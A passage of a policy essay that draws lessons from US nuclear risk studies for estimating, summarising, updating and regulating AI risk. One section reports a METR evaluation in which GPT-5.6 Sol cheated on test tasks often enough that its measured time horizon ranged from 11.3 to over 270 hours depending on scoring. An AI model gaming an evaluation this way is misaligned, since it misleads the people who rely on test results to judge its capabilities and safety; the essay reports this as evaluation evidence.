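The reactor figure also covered only people who would die soon after an accident. According to a footnote to the charts, this made the comparison with other accidents consistent. The summary reported later cancers separately. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, it gave about 170 extra cancers a year, compared with a normal 17,000. It said that even after a large accident the increase would be "difficult to detect".

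An increase can be hard to detect and still harm many people. Statisticians would struggle to see a rise of 1 per cent in any one year's figures. Yet if it lasted for 30 years, the accident would have caused

170 × 30 = 5,100 cancers

Lewis and colleagues credited WASH-1400 with the first systematic calculations of delayed cancers and land contamination, but added that the study may not have displayed these results prominently.

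The claims were stronger in documents further removed from the calculations. According to the summary, other hazards were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors "to produce large numbers of fatalities". According to the press release, which Hendrie later quoted to Congress, reactors were about 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents". The press release's claim also covers accidents that kill only one person.

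In January 1979, Jim Lehrer told viewers of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that a serious reactor accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, once in a million years. The estimate in the executive summary implied that a core would melt somewhere in the country once every 200 years. The two figures are compatible because most core melts would kill few people, but viewers couldn't tell that Lehrer's figure left out most core melts.

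The NRC wrote in the summary that the study had "made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks", but a reader who has just seen reactors listed far below lightning will probably judge the risks acceptable. Udall said on the same programme that people had used the study to help pass the Price-Anderson limit on the industry's liability.

### Udall's request and the withdrawal

In March 1977, Udall asked the NRC for a new summary written by an independent group. He told its chairman, Marcus Rowden, of a "widespread belief" that the study's presentation gave a misleading impression of how certain and complete its conclusions were. In April, Rowden offered a technical review instead, which led to Lewis's panel.

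The technical review was worthwhile because an independent group that rewrote the summary without checking the calculations would probably have repeated the study's narrow error band. But the NRC endorsed the old summary for another 21 months, and the panel considered the summary by far the most widely read part of the study among the public and policymakers.

Lewis told the commissioners that the document was not a summary. He thought it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that the NRC should not have attached it to the report. An agency may argue that a technology is safe, but readers expect a summary to give a study's findings, including those that weaken the agency's case.

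On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary of WASH-1400 and declared the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. It told its staff to send the panel's report and the new policy statement to every known recipient of the study, and to include both with any later copies. Staff could still compare reactors with other hazards, but only if they stated how uncertain the reactor figures were.

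Two days later, the *Washington Post*'s headline was "'75 Report on Reactor Safety Is Called Unreliable by NRC". The *New York Times* had "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Neither headline mentioned that the NRC had supported wider use of PRA in regulation in the same statement. The NRC's historian calls the episode "a public humiliation" that seemed to make the study irrelevant. Overselling its total risk estimate had also discredited its useful work, including the findings about small leaks and human error that mattered at Three Mile Island two months later.

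### Warnings in the charts

The NRC took more care with NUREG-1150. The commissioners approved it in December 1990 on four conditions, and Taylor reports that three of them were clarifications to the summary report.

Reviewers had already made the staff change how they presented the results. Kouts's committee advised caution about any estimated core damage frequency well below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the staff added warnings to figures and tables throughout the report. Someone who copies a single chart is more likely to copy a warning printed on it than one in the introduction. The American Nuclear Society's reviewers complained that some observations in the closing chapters had no apparent basis in the analysis. Taylor (1990) told the commissioners in *Final Version of NUREG-1150* that the staff had revised the chapters on the study's wider lessons to match the detailed results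 better. The 1975 summary had a similar fault that nobody corrected before publication.

The NRC's standing safety advisers thought the staff had become too cautious. The study had taken almost five years and $17 million, and the advisers were disappointed that the staff claimed "virtually no general conclusions" could follow from it. They also wanted only people who thoroughly understood the study's limitations to use its results. The staff could have addressed both concerns by summarising the findings that didn't depend on exact numbers, such as the importance of fires at Peach Bottom.

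NUREG-1150 also left out its analysts' estimates of the public harm from earthquake damage at two plants. The staff cited issues related to the other harm that a large earthquake would cause. The safety advisers objected to the omission because the results might show weak points in the containment buildings. Readers may find the staff's reason thin, but they know that the results exist and why they are missing. The AEC never told the public either of these things about its 1965 update.

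### One headline figure for an AI model

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets out the evidence and the disagreements among experts, and a separate summary for policymakers selects what they most need. Because the report doesn't recommend particular policies, its writers have less reason to slant the summary than the AEC's successors had in 1975. But officials may read only the summary and miss any doubts it leaves out. A government study with a total risk figure would be harder to summarise, because journalists could repeat the total alone.

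A result that METR published in June 2026 shows how much a single figure can leave out. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher when those attempts count as successes than when they count as failures.

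The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest because of a decision about what to count. Running more tests would narrow the error band around each value but still leave three different answers. Reporting only 270 hours would have given the model credit for work it had not done honestly. Reporting only 11.3 hours would have hidden the fact that the model cheated often enough to change the result greatly, which is itself a safety finding. METR did not consider the figures robust, but publishing all three at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the scoring.

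### Rules for a summary

The analysts who carry out an AI risk study should write its summary, because they know which results are weak. The sponsor's press office should not edit it. Ministers who want to argue that AI is safe, or that it needs stricter rules, can do so in a separate document under their own names.

The study's reviewers should check every claim in the summary against the full report before either is published. They should check the press release too, since a small change of wording in 1975 turned a claim about mass deaths into one about any fatal accident. Someone from outside the field should then read the summary and explain what they think the total means. If they mistake the chance of the worst outcome for the chance of any serious accident, as Lehrer's viewers might have, the analysts need to rewrite the summary.

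Some comparisons should be barred:

- a calculated risk next to a count of past deaths, unless the calculated figure has its error band beside it;
- immediate deaths from one hazard next to all deaths from another;
- any game of chance, because its odds are known exactly;
- a percentage of some normal death rate without the number of people it represents.

The best argument for comparing a risk with other hazards is that people need help understanding small probabilities, but analysts can often provide that help by restating the risk itself. If a catastrophe has a constant one-in-1,000 chance each year, there is about a 5 per cent chance of at least one in 50 years.

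A total risk estimate should always come with its error band, the main scenarios it leaves out, the share of the result that depends on expert opinion, and any serious disagreement among the reviewers. It should also include both the median and the mean, because a minister who sees only the median of a very uncertain estimate will expect far too few catastrophes.

Sponsors are most tempted to withhold a result once they know it is bad, so they should set a publication date before the work starts. The Joint Committee and the AEC might have thought harder about Pittman's warning if they had already promised to publish the update. If part of a result would help an attacker, the sponsor should disclose that this part exists, who decided to withhold it and when they will reconsider. In their own statement on the withheld evidence, the reviewers should say whether it would raise or lower the published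 total. Otherwise, a government could withhold only the evidence that made the risk look worse.

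## Keeping an estimate current as models change

Even a well-reviewed and honestly summarised estimate describes the world as it was when the analysts stopped collecting evidence. The reactor studies took years, and the plants changed while the analysts worked. AI models change much faster, so a public body that took as many years would publish estimates for systems that developers had long since replaced.

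### How long the reactor studies took

| Stage | WASH-1400 | NUREG-1150 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis begins | 1972 | 1985 |
| First draft | August 1974 | February 1987 |
| Second draft | None | June 1989 |
| Final version | October 1975 | December 1990 |
| Last major outside review | September 1978 | August 1990 |

The NUREG-1150 analysts stopped accepting new information in February 1988, so their newest evidence was nearly three years old when the final version came out. Kouts's committee, whose review Taylor sent to the commissioners, accepted that any study needs a cutoff date but cited a November 1989 EPRI study that this one had missed. The EPRI study covered accidents in which radioactivity bypasses the containment building. It used details from 21 plants and found that the size of the release depended heavily on factors such as room layout and whether the radioactive material passed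 through water. The committee thought this could change some of NUREG-1150's results considerably.

The methods in NUREG-1150 were even older. The study left out errors of commission, in which an operator does something harmful rather than failing to do something necessary. In replies that Taylor sent to the commissioners in 1991, the staff said these errors were omitted because nobody had a good enough way to model them when the analysis began in 1985.

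### The repairs at Zion

Zion, a plant north of Chicago, was one of the five plants studied in NUREG-1150. Analysts at EG&G Idaho put its core damage frequency at 340 per million reactor-years in *Analysis of core damage frequency*, which reworked an analysis published in October 1986. This was much higher than the figures for Surry and Sequoyah, two plants of the same general type. About 85 per cent of Zion's estimate came from a single problem. If the plant lost a certain supply of cooling water, the seals in the main coolant pumps could fail and the reactor would start to lose its own coolant.

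Zion's owner, Commonwealth Edison, promised to make the water supply more dependable, fit better seals and improve the operating procedures. If these changes removed the problem entirely, the core damage frequency would fall to

340 × (1 − 0.85) = 51 per million reactor-years

The contractor told Kouts's committee that the improvements could bring Zion roughly into line with the similar plants in the study. In the second draft, most of the risk to the public at Zion came from accidents in which the containment failed early. The improvements would make those much less likely, so accidents that bypassed the containment would make up more of the remaining risk. Someone who used the draft to choose Zion's next safety measure might have chosen the wrong one.

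The committee asked the NRC to state the changes' likely effect in the final version, and the staff agreed to account for them. The committee didn't regard the outdated figure as a failure, because it thought such a study was mainly useful for finding weaknesses that owners could repair. If an AI risk study led developers to fix their worst safeguard, its estimate would also become outdated for a good reason.

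### How many leading models a study would outlast

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, a count that runs to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, a study that took three years would outlast

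156 weeks / 7 weeks ≈ 22 leading models

Dividing by a median is a rough method, but 17 changes in 28 months is also about one every seven weeks.

A new model can take the top score without changing the risk. When OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, it scored 150.5 on Epoch AI's general capability index, half a point more than GPT-5 had two months earlier. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 covers nine points, so the newer model may not have been more capable. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift slightly as it adds data, and that developers can train models to do well on particular tests. A general index is also a poor measure of any one danger, such as help with growing a virus.

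The risk can also change when no new model tops the index, and an analyst who updates an estimate only when one does would miss that change. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. It scored 152.7, more than eight points below the best models of the time but less than a point below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months before. Outsiders could use Gemini 3 Pro only through services that Google controlled, but they can run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, where no company can watch for misuse or cut off a user.

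The figure of 22 is therefore how often somebody would need to check an estimate, and the estimate itself would need to change less often. Evidence about people goes out of date too. Hong and colleagues' randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, for instance, used AI models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones before the results appeared.

### Models that the NRC keeps running

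For everyday decisions, the NRC came to rely on standing models of individual plants, which it can revise without starting a new study. Idaho National Laboratory maintains these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models, which cover the operating US reactors and use event trees and fault trees in a common format. The 2005 station blackout figures came from them.

The common format keeps the structure of a model separate from its inputs. If an owner adds a pump, analysts change the fault trees for that plant. If operating records show that diesel generators fail more often than people thought, analysts can put the new failure rate into every model without redrawing the trees.

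NRC staff can also use a model to judge an event soon after it happens. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 17 per million years, and one of its generators turns out to have been broken for 30 days. An analyst sets that generator's chance of failure to 1 and runs the model again, which gives, say, 53 per million years. The fault has added

(53 − 17) × 30/365 ≈ 3 in a million

to the chance of core damage. Nobody has to convene a panel or write a new report to get this answer.

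Plant owners have their own PRAs, and the NRC has set rules for keeping some of them current. Under a 2007 rule, the owner of a plant with a newer type of licence must have a PRA by the time the plant first loads fuel, maintain the PRA, and upgrade it every four years to meet recent standards. Owners of older plants have no such general duty. But an owner who uses a PRA to justify looser requirements for some equipment must review changes to the plant and recent operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, or about every three to four years.

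Four years would be far too long for AI. It would be more useful to copy the separation of structure from inputs and to have an organisation with the continuing job of maintaining the model. Kouts's committee thought a plant's own staff should take part in its PRA during and after the study, because much of the benefit came from people who understood the model and used it in their daily work.

### What a lasting AI model would look like

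SaferAI's cyberattack models already have part of this design, because the experts tied their estimates to a ranked list of test tasks. When a new AI model appears, analysts can test how far up the list it gets and use the existing estimates.

The NUREG-1150 analysts used a similar shortcut. Their detailed computer models of radioactive releases were too slow to run thousands of times, so they ran them perhaps 10 or 20 times for each plant and fitted simple equations to the results to estimate the cases in between. This works only within the range that the slow calculations cover. Similarly, once an AI model solves the hardest task on SaferAI's list, analysts using the list can't register further improvement until they find harder tasks and ask the experts again.

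Experts can practically be consulted again if the questions are few. Kouts's committee doubted that anyone would repeat NUREG-1150's full expert elicitation within the next several years, because it had cost so much, but thought elicitation on single issues might be feasible. A public body could keep a panel of specialists on call and ask them about one step of one scenario at a time.

The body would also need a log of its assumptions. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held in 2026 wanted analysts to record the assumption behind each input, the evidence for it and how confident they were. When news arrived, the people maintaining the model could then look up which assumptions it affected. Part of such a log for ransomware attacks on small firms might look like this (the entries are invented):

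| Input | Assumption | Evidence | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Few people without hacking skills take part | Police and industry reports | Investigators trace several attacks to novices who relied on AI |
| Chance of success | The best AI model fails the harder test tasks | Test results | A new model solves one of them |
| Access to AI | The best models are available only through their developers | Release policies | Someone publishes or steals a comparable model |
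| Defences | Small firms are slow to install security updates | Surveys of firms | AI tools begin to install updates for them |

Suppose 1,000 attackers make two attempts a year each, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is

1,000 × 2 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $10 million a year

The analysts then raise the success rate to 1.5 per cent after a new test result, and the estimated loss rises to $15 million. Later, a developer releases a comparable model for anyone to download, so the analysts double the number of attackers, and the estimated loss rises to $30 million. An official who sees that the estimate has tripled can check the log, find that the release accounts for more of the rise than the test result, and ask what evidence supports the doubling.

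Analysts can also use new evidence to test the risk model before they update it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result of an uplift trial with what the model would have predicted. Analysts who simply replaced the old figure with the new one would lose one of their few chances to find out how good their estimates were.

Some inputs will get harder to update, such as the baseline for attackers who work without AI. As criminals come to use AI for routine work, records of attacks without it will become scarce. Jackson and colleagues expect that analysts may then have to run trials with recruited participants to get a baseline. A body that intends to maintain a risk model for ten years should collect those baselines early.

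### When to update

The workshop did not agree on how often analysts should update a risk model. Participants generally preferred to act on changes in the evidence rather than on fixed dates alone. Jackson and colleagues give four plausible triggers:

- the release of a much more capable AI model;
- a report of a new kind of attack;
- the results of a new capability test;
- the failure of a core assumption.

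With fixed dates alone, analysts may update too seldom when AI is changing quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

Some company policies still schedule reviews by date. Google DeepMind has committed to reviewing its list of risk areas and its danger levels at least once a year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind only 10 per cent for how it would handle risks discovered after a model's release, because the company had not explained how such a discovery would lead to new risk modelling.

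Small changes can add up without setting off any trigger. If analysts ignore any change that would raise the estimate by less than 25 per cent, ten changes of 10 per cent each would raise the true figure 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰) while the published one stayed the same. A body should therefore also recalculate the whole estimate on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year. Somebody also has to notice when a trigger has been met, and for many triggers the first evidence would be in developers' private test results and usage records.

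The larger doubt is whether there is enough money and staff to keep an estimate current. Workshop participants feared that both risk modelling and AI testing had too few resources to keep up with new risks. Companies face the same problem in their own audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes continuous reassessment as the fastest way to respond to new risks, but as suitable mainly for well-resourced teams that already monitor risks closely.

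Routine updates look affordable on a rough calculation. Suppose a body maintains 20 scenarios with ten inputs each, and must recheck a quarter of the 200 inputs for each new leading model, at two working days per input. If a new leading model appears every seven weeks, that is 100 days of work per model, or about three people working full time. New trials and new rounds of elicitation would cost more and could take months. A body with a small budget would do better to keep five scenarios current than to let 20 go out of date.

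### Can anyone review updates that fast?

Kouts's committee took 14 months, from June 1989 to August 1990, to review a single draft. Over a period that long, the lead on Epoch AI's index would change about nine times. A body that waited for a full review of every update would publish estimates that were already out of date, but publishing before the review was finished might lead officials to rely on numbers that nobody outside the body had checked.

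The reactor industry's standard for PRAs, which the NRC has endorsed, distinguishes maintenance from an upgrade. Updating a model to reflect changes to the plant or new data counts as maintenance and doesn't require a new peer review. Outside reviewers have to examine an upgrade, which means adopting a new method or changing the model's scope in a way that affects the important accidents. Every year or two, an AI body could likewise have reviewers examine its list of scenarios, the steps in each and the rules for turning test results into probabilities. Between reviews, its staff could replace a test result within days, after a second analyst had checked it.

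Somebody still has to classify each change, and NUREG-1150 shows how that can go wrong. A panel of experts had estimated how a containment building would fail if the pressure inside rose over hours. The analysts later realised they also needed estimates for a rise within seconds. They didn't have the resources to ask the panel again, so staff at Sandia extended the experts' answers to the fast case themselves. The panel did not review the new figures, and Kouts's committee couldn't find them in the documents it had. The figures answered a different question from the one the panel had considered, though they may have looked like new values for an old input.

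Quick updates also let a sponsor lower an estimate quietly. An agency under political pressure could make a series of small changes, each defensible, that all reduce the total. Publishing every version with the reasons for each change would make this easier to spot. Reviewers could then examine the changes together at their next full review and ask why they all lowered the estimate.

Reviewing structure and inputs at different speeds works as long as the structure stays sound. It helps least when AI does something that none of the scenarios includes, such as carrying out an attack that no person directed. The analysts then have no input to replace, and they need new steps, new estimates and a proper review. Until this work is done, the body should mark its total as out of date and say which scenario is missing. It could still publish estimates for individual scenarios that the discovery doesn't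 affect.

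## How far an estimate should bind policy

Keeping an estimate current is worth the effort only if somebody acts on it. Officials could use an estimate to choose an institute's next test or to stop a company from releasing a model. In January 1979, after Lewis's panel had reported, the NRC issued written rules to its staff on how much weight to give WASH-1400.

### The instructions of January 1979

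Hendrie sent the instructions to Congress along with the statement that withdrew support for the executive summary. They allowed some uses of the study and of PRA, and restricted others:

- Staff who compared reactors with other hazards had to show how uncertain the study's overall risk curves and tables were, and mention how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far below the limit set by experience.
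- They could rank accident sequences by importance if the sequences were similar enough for gaps in the data not to spoil the comparison.
- They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as "the principal basis for any regulatory decision", though they could use them to compare designs or requirements if they took the panel's criticisms into account.
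- They could not base a decision about a particular site on the study's model of accident consequences until somebody had refined and tested it.

The instructions treat comparisons more leniently than absolute values because an error shared by two designs doesn't change which one ranks as safer. But it can make both appear to meet a limit that they exceed. Suppose analysts estimate 40 core damage events per million reactor-years for an old design and 20 for a new one, and both figures are ten times too low. If the legal limit is 100, both estimates meet it, but the true values of 400 and 200 exceed it.

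The commissioners also ordered a review of how far past licensing decisions had relied on WASH-1400, and gave the staff until 30 June to write detailed procedures. They wanted "special attention" given to the uses Lewis's panel had recommended, such as reassessing existing rules and setting priorities for research and inspection. In their policy statement, they supported "the extended use" of PRA in regulatory decisions.

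### How the staff understood them

In the 1990 report that Taylor sent to the commissioners, Kouts's committee wrote that the NRC had in effect rejected WASH-1400 and had directed its staff to avoid the study and its methodology in regulation. Kouts knew the events well because he had been a member of Lewis's panel, but the 1979 text contains no such ban.

Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, helps to explain the difference in a recollection quoted by the NRC's historian. He said the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". Anyone who used PRA had to meet conditions that nobody had yet spelled out in detail. Office directors had to consult a review committee if questions arose, and the commissioners were checking earlier decisions for too much reliance on the study. Staff could avoid these risks by leaving PRA out, so they probably did so without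 being ordered to.

European regulators accepted the method sooner, partly because Reginald Farmer and his colleagues in Britain had already been using similar methods. According to Kouts's committee, engineers in Sweden and Germany changed nuclear plant designs in response to risk studies. The committee's Swedish and German members may have judged their own countries too favorably. Even so, the United States, which had paid for the first full study, was slower to act on its findings.

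### The neglected ranking and Three Mile Island

The NRC was already neglecting the study's findings before 1979. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues found that its research and regulatory groups both gave too little priority to small coolant leaks, human error and disruptions to normal operation.

Small leaks need a different response from the large pipe breaks that designers had planned for. After a large break, reactor pressure drops quickly, and automatic systems flood the core using pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure. After a small leak, the pressure stays too high for those pumps, so the plant needs smaller, high-pressure pumps and operators who understand what is happening.

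On 28 March 1979, equipment circulating water through Three Mile Island's secondary cooling system failed. In Bartel's account, the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure in the reactor, but it then failed to close, and coolant kept escaping through it. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted.

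Bartel doesn't claim that WASH-1400 predicted the accident. Rasmussen's team had studied Surry, whose reactor came from a different manufacturer and had different steam generators. The team hadn't identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. But the NRC could have acted without an exact prediction. If it had given small leaks priority when the study came out in October 1975, it would have had more than three years to improve operators' training and instruments. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the accident. The January instructions can hardly have contributed to the accident, since they came only 69 days before it.

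A presidential commission under John Kemeny pointed out that the Three Mile Island accident was of the type WASH-1400 had found most probable for a similar reactor. The NRC then began relying more on probabilistic risk assessment, and by 1982 its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important for licensing, new requirements and research priorities. Some findings took much longer to affect the rules. WASH-1400 had also identified station blackout as an important risk, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

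### Safety goals and Guide 1.174

The NRC also had to decide how safe a reactor should be. Under the safety goals it adopted in 1986, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. Americans' risk of accidental death from other causes was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal was

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000

or one in two million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. In 1990 the commissioners added a simpler benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

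A plant that misses the NRC's safety goals doesn't break the law. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether all plants need a new requirement. The Zion plant's risk estimate was more than three times the benchmark, but the NRC let the plant keep running while its owner made improvements.

In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters" as far as the methods and data allowed. It said PRA should complement the existing fixed requirements and support defence in depth, the principle of using several layers of protection in case one fails. The commissioners had said something close to this in 1979, but this time the NRC followed it with a practical guide.

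Regulatory Guide 1.174, published in 1998, tells plant owners how to use PRA to justify a change to the terms of their licence. It sets these limits on the increase in core damage frequency:

| Increase per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it, normally without needing the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 100 |
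| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 17 per million, and its owner wants more time to repair a broken generator before shutting down the reactor. If the change adds 3 per million, the total becomes 20 and the request passes the numerical test. The owner must also show that the plant would still meet the regulations or qualify for an exemption, and that it would keep its defence in depth and adequate safety margins. The owner must then monitor the effects of the change. If the change left the plant dependent on one pump, the NRC could refuse it despite the low number. The NRC also warns in its guide against treating the limits as exact boundaries. Such decisions are called risk-informed because the estimate is only one consideration.

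Since 2000, the NRC has also used estimates to decide how closely to inspect a plant. If inspectors find a failing that adds more than 1 per million reactor-years to the core damage frequency, they can give the failing a worse rating, with still worse ratings above 10 and 100 per million. Worse ratings lead to more inspections. This makes the estimate close to an automatic trigger for closer scrutiny, but the plant can usually keep running.

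The NRC has been reluctant to make the safety goals binding. Its staff drafted rules for new kinds of reactor that would have made the health goals a legal requirement. In March 2024 the commissioners told them to remove the goals and let applicants propose their own measures of risk for the NRC's approval. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wider rewrite of the agency's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. A short deadline leaves less time to argue over a PRA, so the NRC may rely more on fixed requirements or on the applicant's own estimate.

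### Three uses for an AI estimate

An AI safety institute could use an estimate to set its testing and research priorities. Mistakes here do relatively little harm. If the institute wrongly puts phishing above attacks on power grids, it wastes some tests and can change the order next year. The danger is that it ignores the analysts' ranking of risks, as the NRC did with small leaks. A government could require the institute to publish its priorities next to that ranking each year and explain every large difference. The institute could still disagree with the analysts, but others would notice if it ignored them.

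An estimate could also inform the decision to release a model, alongside other tests like those in Guide 1.174. The developer would need to show that the model adds little risk, complies with the law and has several independent safeguards, with a safety margin for capabilities that users may discover later. The developer would also need to monitor the model and withdraw it if problems appeared. It can't do this for copies that people have downloaded, so a developer planning to release a model for download should need a larger margin.

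Measuring the added risk is harder for AI than for a reactor. Suppose the chance of a particular attack is one in 1,000 a year without AI, and access to any one of five companies' models would double it. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use one of the other four, even though the five together have doubled the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. A regulator would therefore have to set the baseline for all the companies.

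The strictest use of an estimate is to trigger a duty automatically when it exceeds a risk threshold, such as a one-in-10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The company may then have to add safeguards, tell the regulator or cancel the release. Koessler and colleagues think such thresholds should inform these decisions for now, but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

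Suppose a government approves an AI model only if its estimated risk is below a fixed limit. If the errors are log-normal, and an estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being more than ten times too high and the same chance of being more than ten times too low, a model with three times the permitted risk would pass about 22 per cent of the time. A model with a third of the permitted risk would fail just as often. If the government instead required estimates to be below a tenth of the limit, a model exactly at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time, but a model with a third of the permitted risk would fail about 80 per cent of the time. Risk modelling can't determine whether it is worse to approve a model that exceeds the limit or to reject one that meets it, so someone has to make that judgement when setting the rule.

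For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold far more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The threshold will still be in the wrong place if the risk estimate behind it is wrong, but people can debate that estimate before the company has a finished model to sell.

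### Thresholds in law and company policy

The clearest automatic trigger in current law is the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination, roughly as the Act does.

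The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate systemic risks and to decide in advance which risks they will accept. They define risk levels mainly by capabilities and can add risk estimates. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing a margin for uncertainty. This commitment is firm, but each company chooses its own levels, so how strict the limits are depends on what the companies choose and what the AI Office insists on.

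California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues see the law as part of a move towards measurable limits, but it sets no maximum probability. Two companies could agree that an attack might kill more than 50 people but disagree on whether to expect it once a decade or once in a million years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, so it also leaves much of the judgement to them.

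At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can reasonably argue that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals get ahead. But if every developer follows that rule, none will pause in a close race, which is when they are under the most pressure to skimp on safety.

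OpenAI's thresholds had more effect in 2026. In August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

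OpenAI applied the label to its flagship model, Astra, although the label brought restrictions and bad publicity. This is some evidence that a company can follow its own rules even when they work against its interests. However, OpenAI decided both that Astra was dangerous and that the safeguards on it were good enough. Outsiders couldn't use the threshold to check the decision about safeguards, because the threshold describes what a model can do and does not limit the probability of harm.

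### Should a limit bind?

People who want binding limits argue that if the decision is left to a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model, it will be tempted to accept whatever risk the model poses. Koessler and colleagues give this as a reason to set the threshold before anyone knows which models it will affect. Anthropic's change of policy supports the argument, but it also shows that a company can remove a limit it has set for itself. A limit meant to withstand commercial pressure has to be in law, or at least controlled by someone other than the company. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it.

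Governments can also have reasons to want a low estimate, as the AEC did. A government that hopes to win an AI race may be just as reluctant to find a model too dangerous. With a legal limit on risk, it would have to change the law openly or explain why it was making an exception to allow a model that exceeded the limit.

The main argument against binding limits is that people will adjust the inputs. Suppose an estimate multiplies four uncertain quantities and comes out at three times the limit. If the analysts lower each quantity by a quarter, the new estimate is

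3 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.95

times the limit, and the model passes. Specialists often disagree by far more than a quarter, so the analysts could defend each change separately. Nobody would have to lie.

In 1981 the nuclear industry began a study of severe accidents, the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking programme, which used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). By 1984 the study had concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely, would release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated, and posed risks well below the NRC's interim safety goals. Bartel describes these conclusions as part of an effort to prevent new rules. The motive doesn't make them wrong, and NUREG-1150 later supported the finding about smaller releases at Surry. But a regulator who received the study in 1984 couldn't have known which low figures came from better science and which from the industry's interests.

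People can also change the limit itself. In 1967 Farmer proposed a line on a graph that showed how rare an accident had to be for a given release of radioactivity. A British engineer, commenting on the NRC historian's article, recalled finding the line impossible to use in reactor design and persuading Farmer, through intermediaries, to make it less steep. Under the original line, an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer (10^1.5). Under the new one, it had to be only ten times rarer. The engineer had practical reasons, but the change also made the rule more tolerant of large accidents relative to small ones. Official limits also differ between countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

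To make inputs harder to adjust, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of a biological attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Regulators could also make their own estimates, though they would need staff and access. Without such checks, a binding limit may hide the pressure without reducing it, because an analyst can lower an input deep in a long study and perhaps only a reviewer will notice. Overriding an advisory limit is more visible if the official has to publish the reasons.

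An automatic trigger is easier to defend when it leads to more scrutiny than when it leads to a ban. If a model's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, its developer could be required to submit it to extra tests by outsiders or to notify a regulator that can stop the release. A false alarm would then mean weeks of extra work, and companies would have less reason to adjust their estimates to stay under the threshold than if exceeding it could lead to a product's cancellation. The government should base any automatic ban on a condition it can check directly, such as whether outsiders have been able to test the model.

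### Trying out a limit before it binds

A government could test which argument is stronger by setting a limit but not enforcing it at first. For each new model, it would record the estimate and the decision the limit would have required, then let officials and companies decide as they do now. Suppose their decisions differ from the recorded ones ten times, and each time they allow a release the limit would have stopped. If differences in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000 (1/2¹⁰). Such a result would suggest that officials and companies are yielding to pressure, unless the limit was far too strict.

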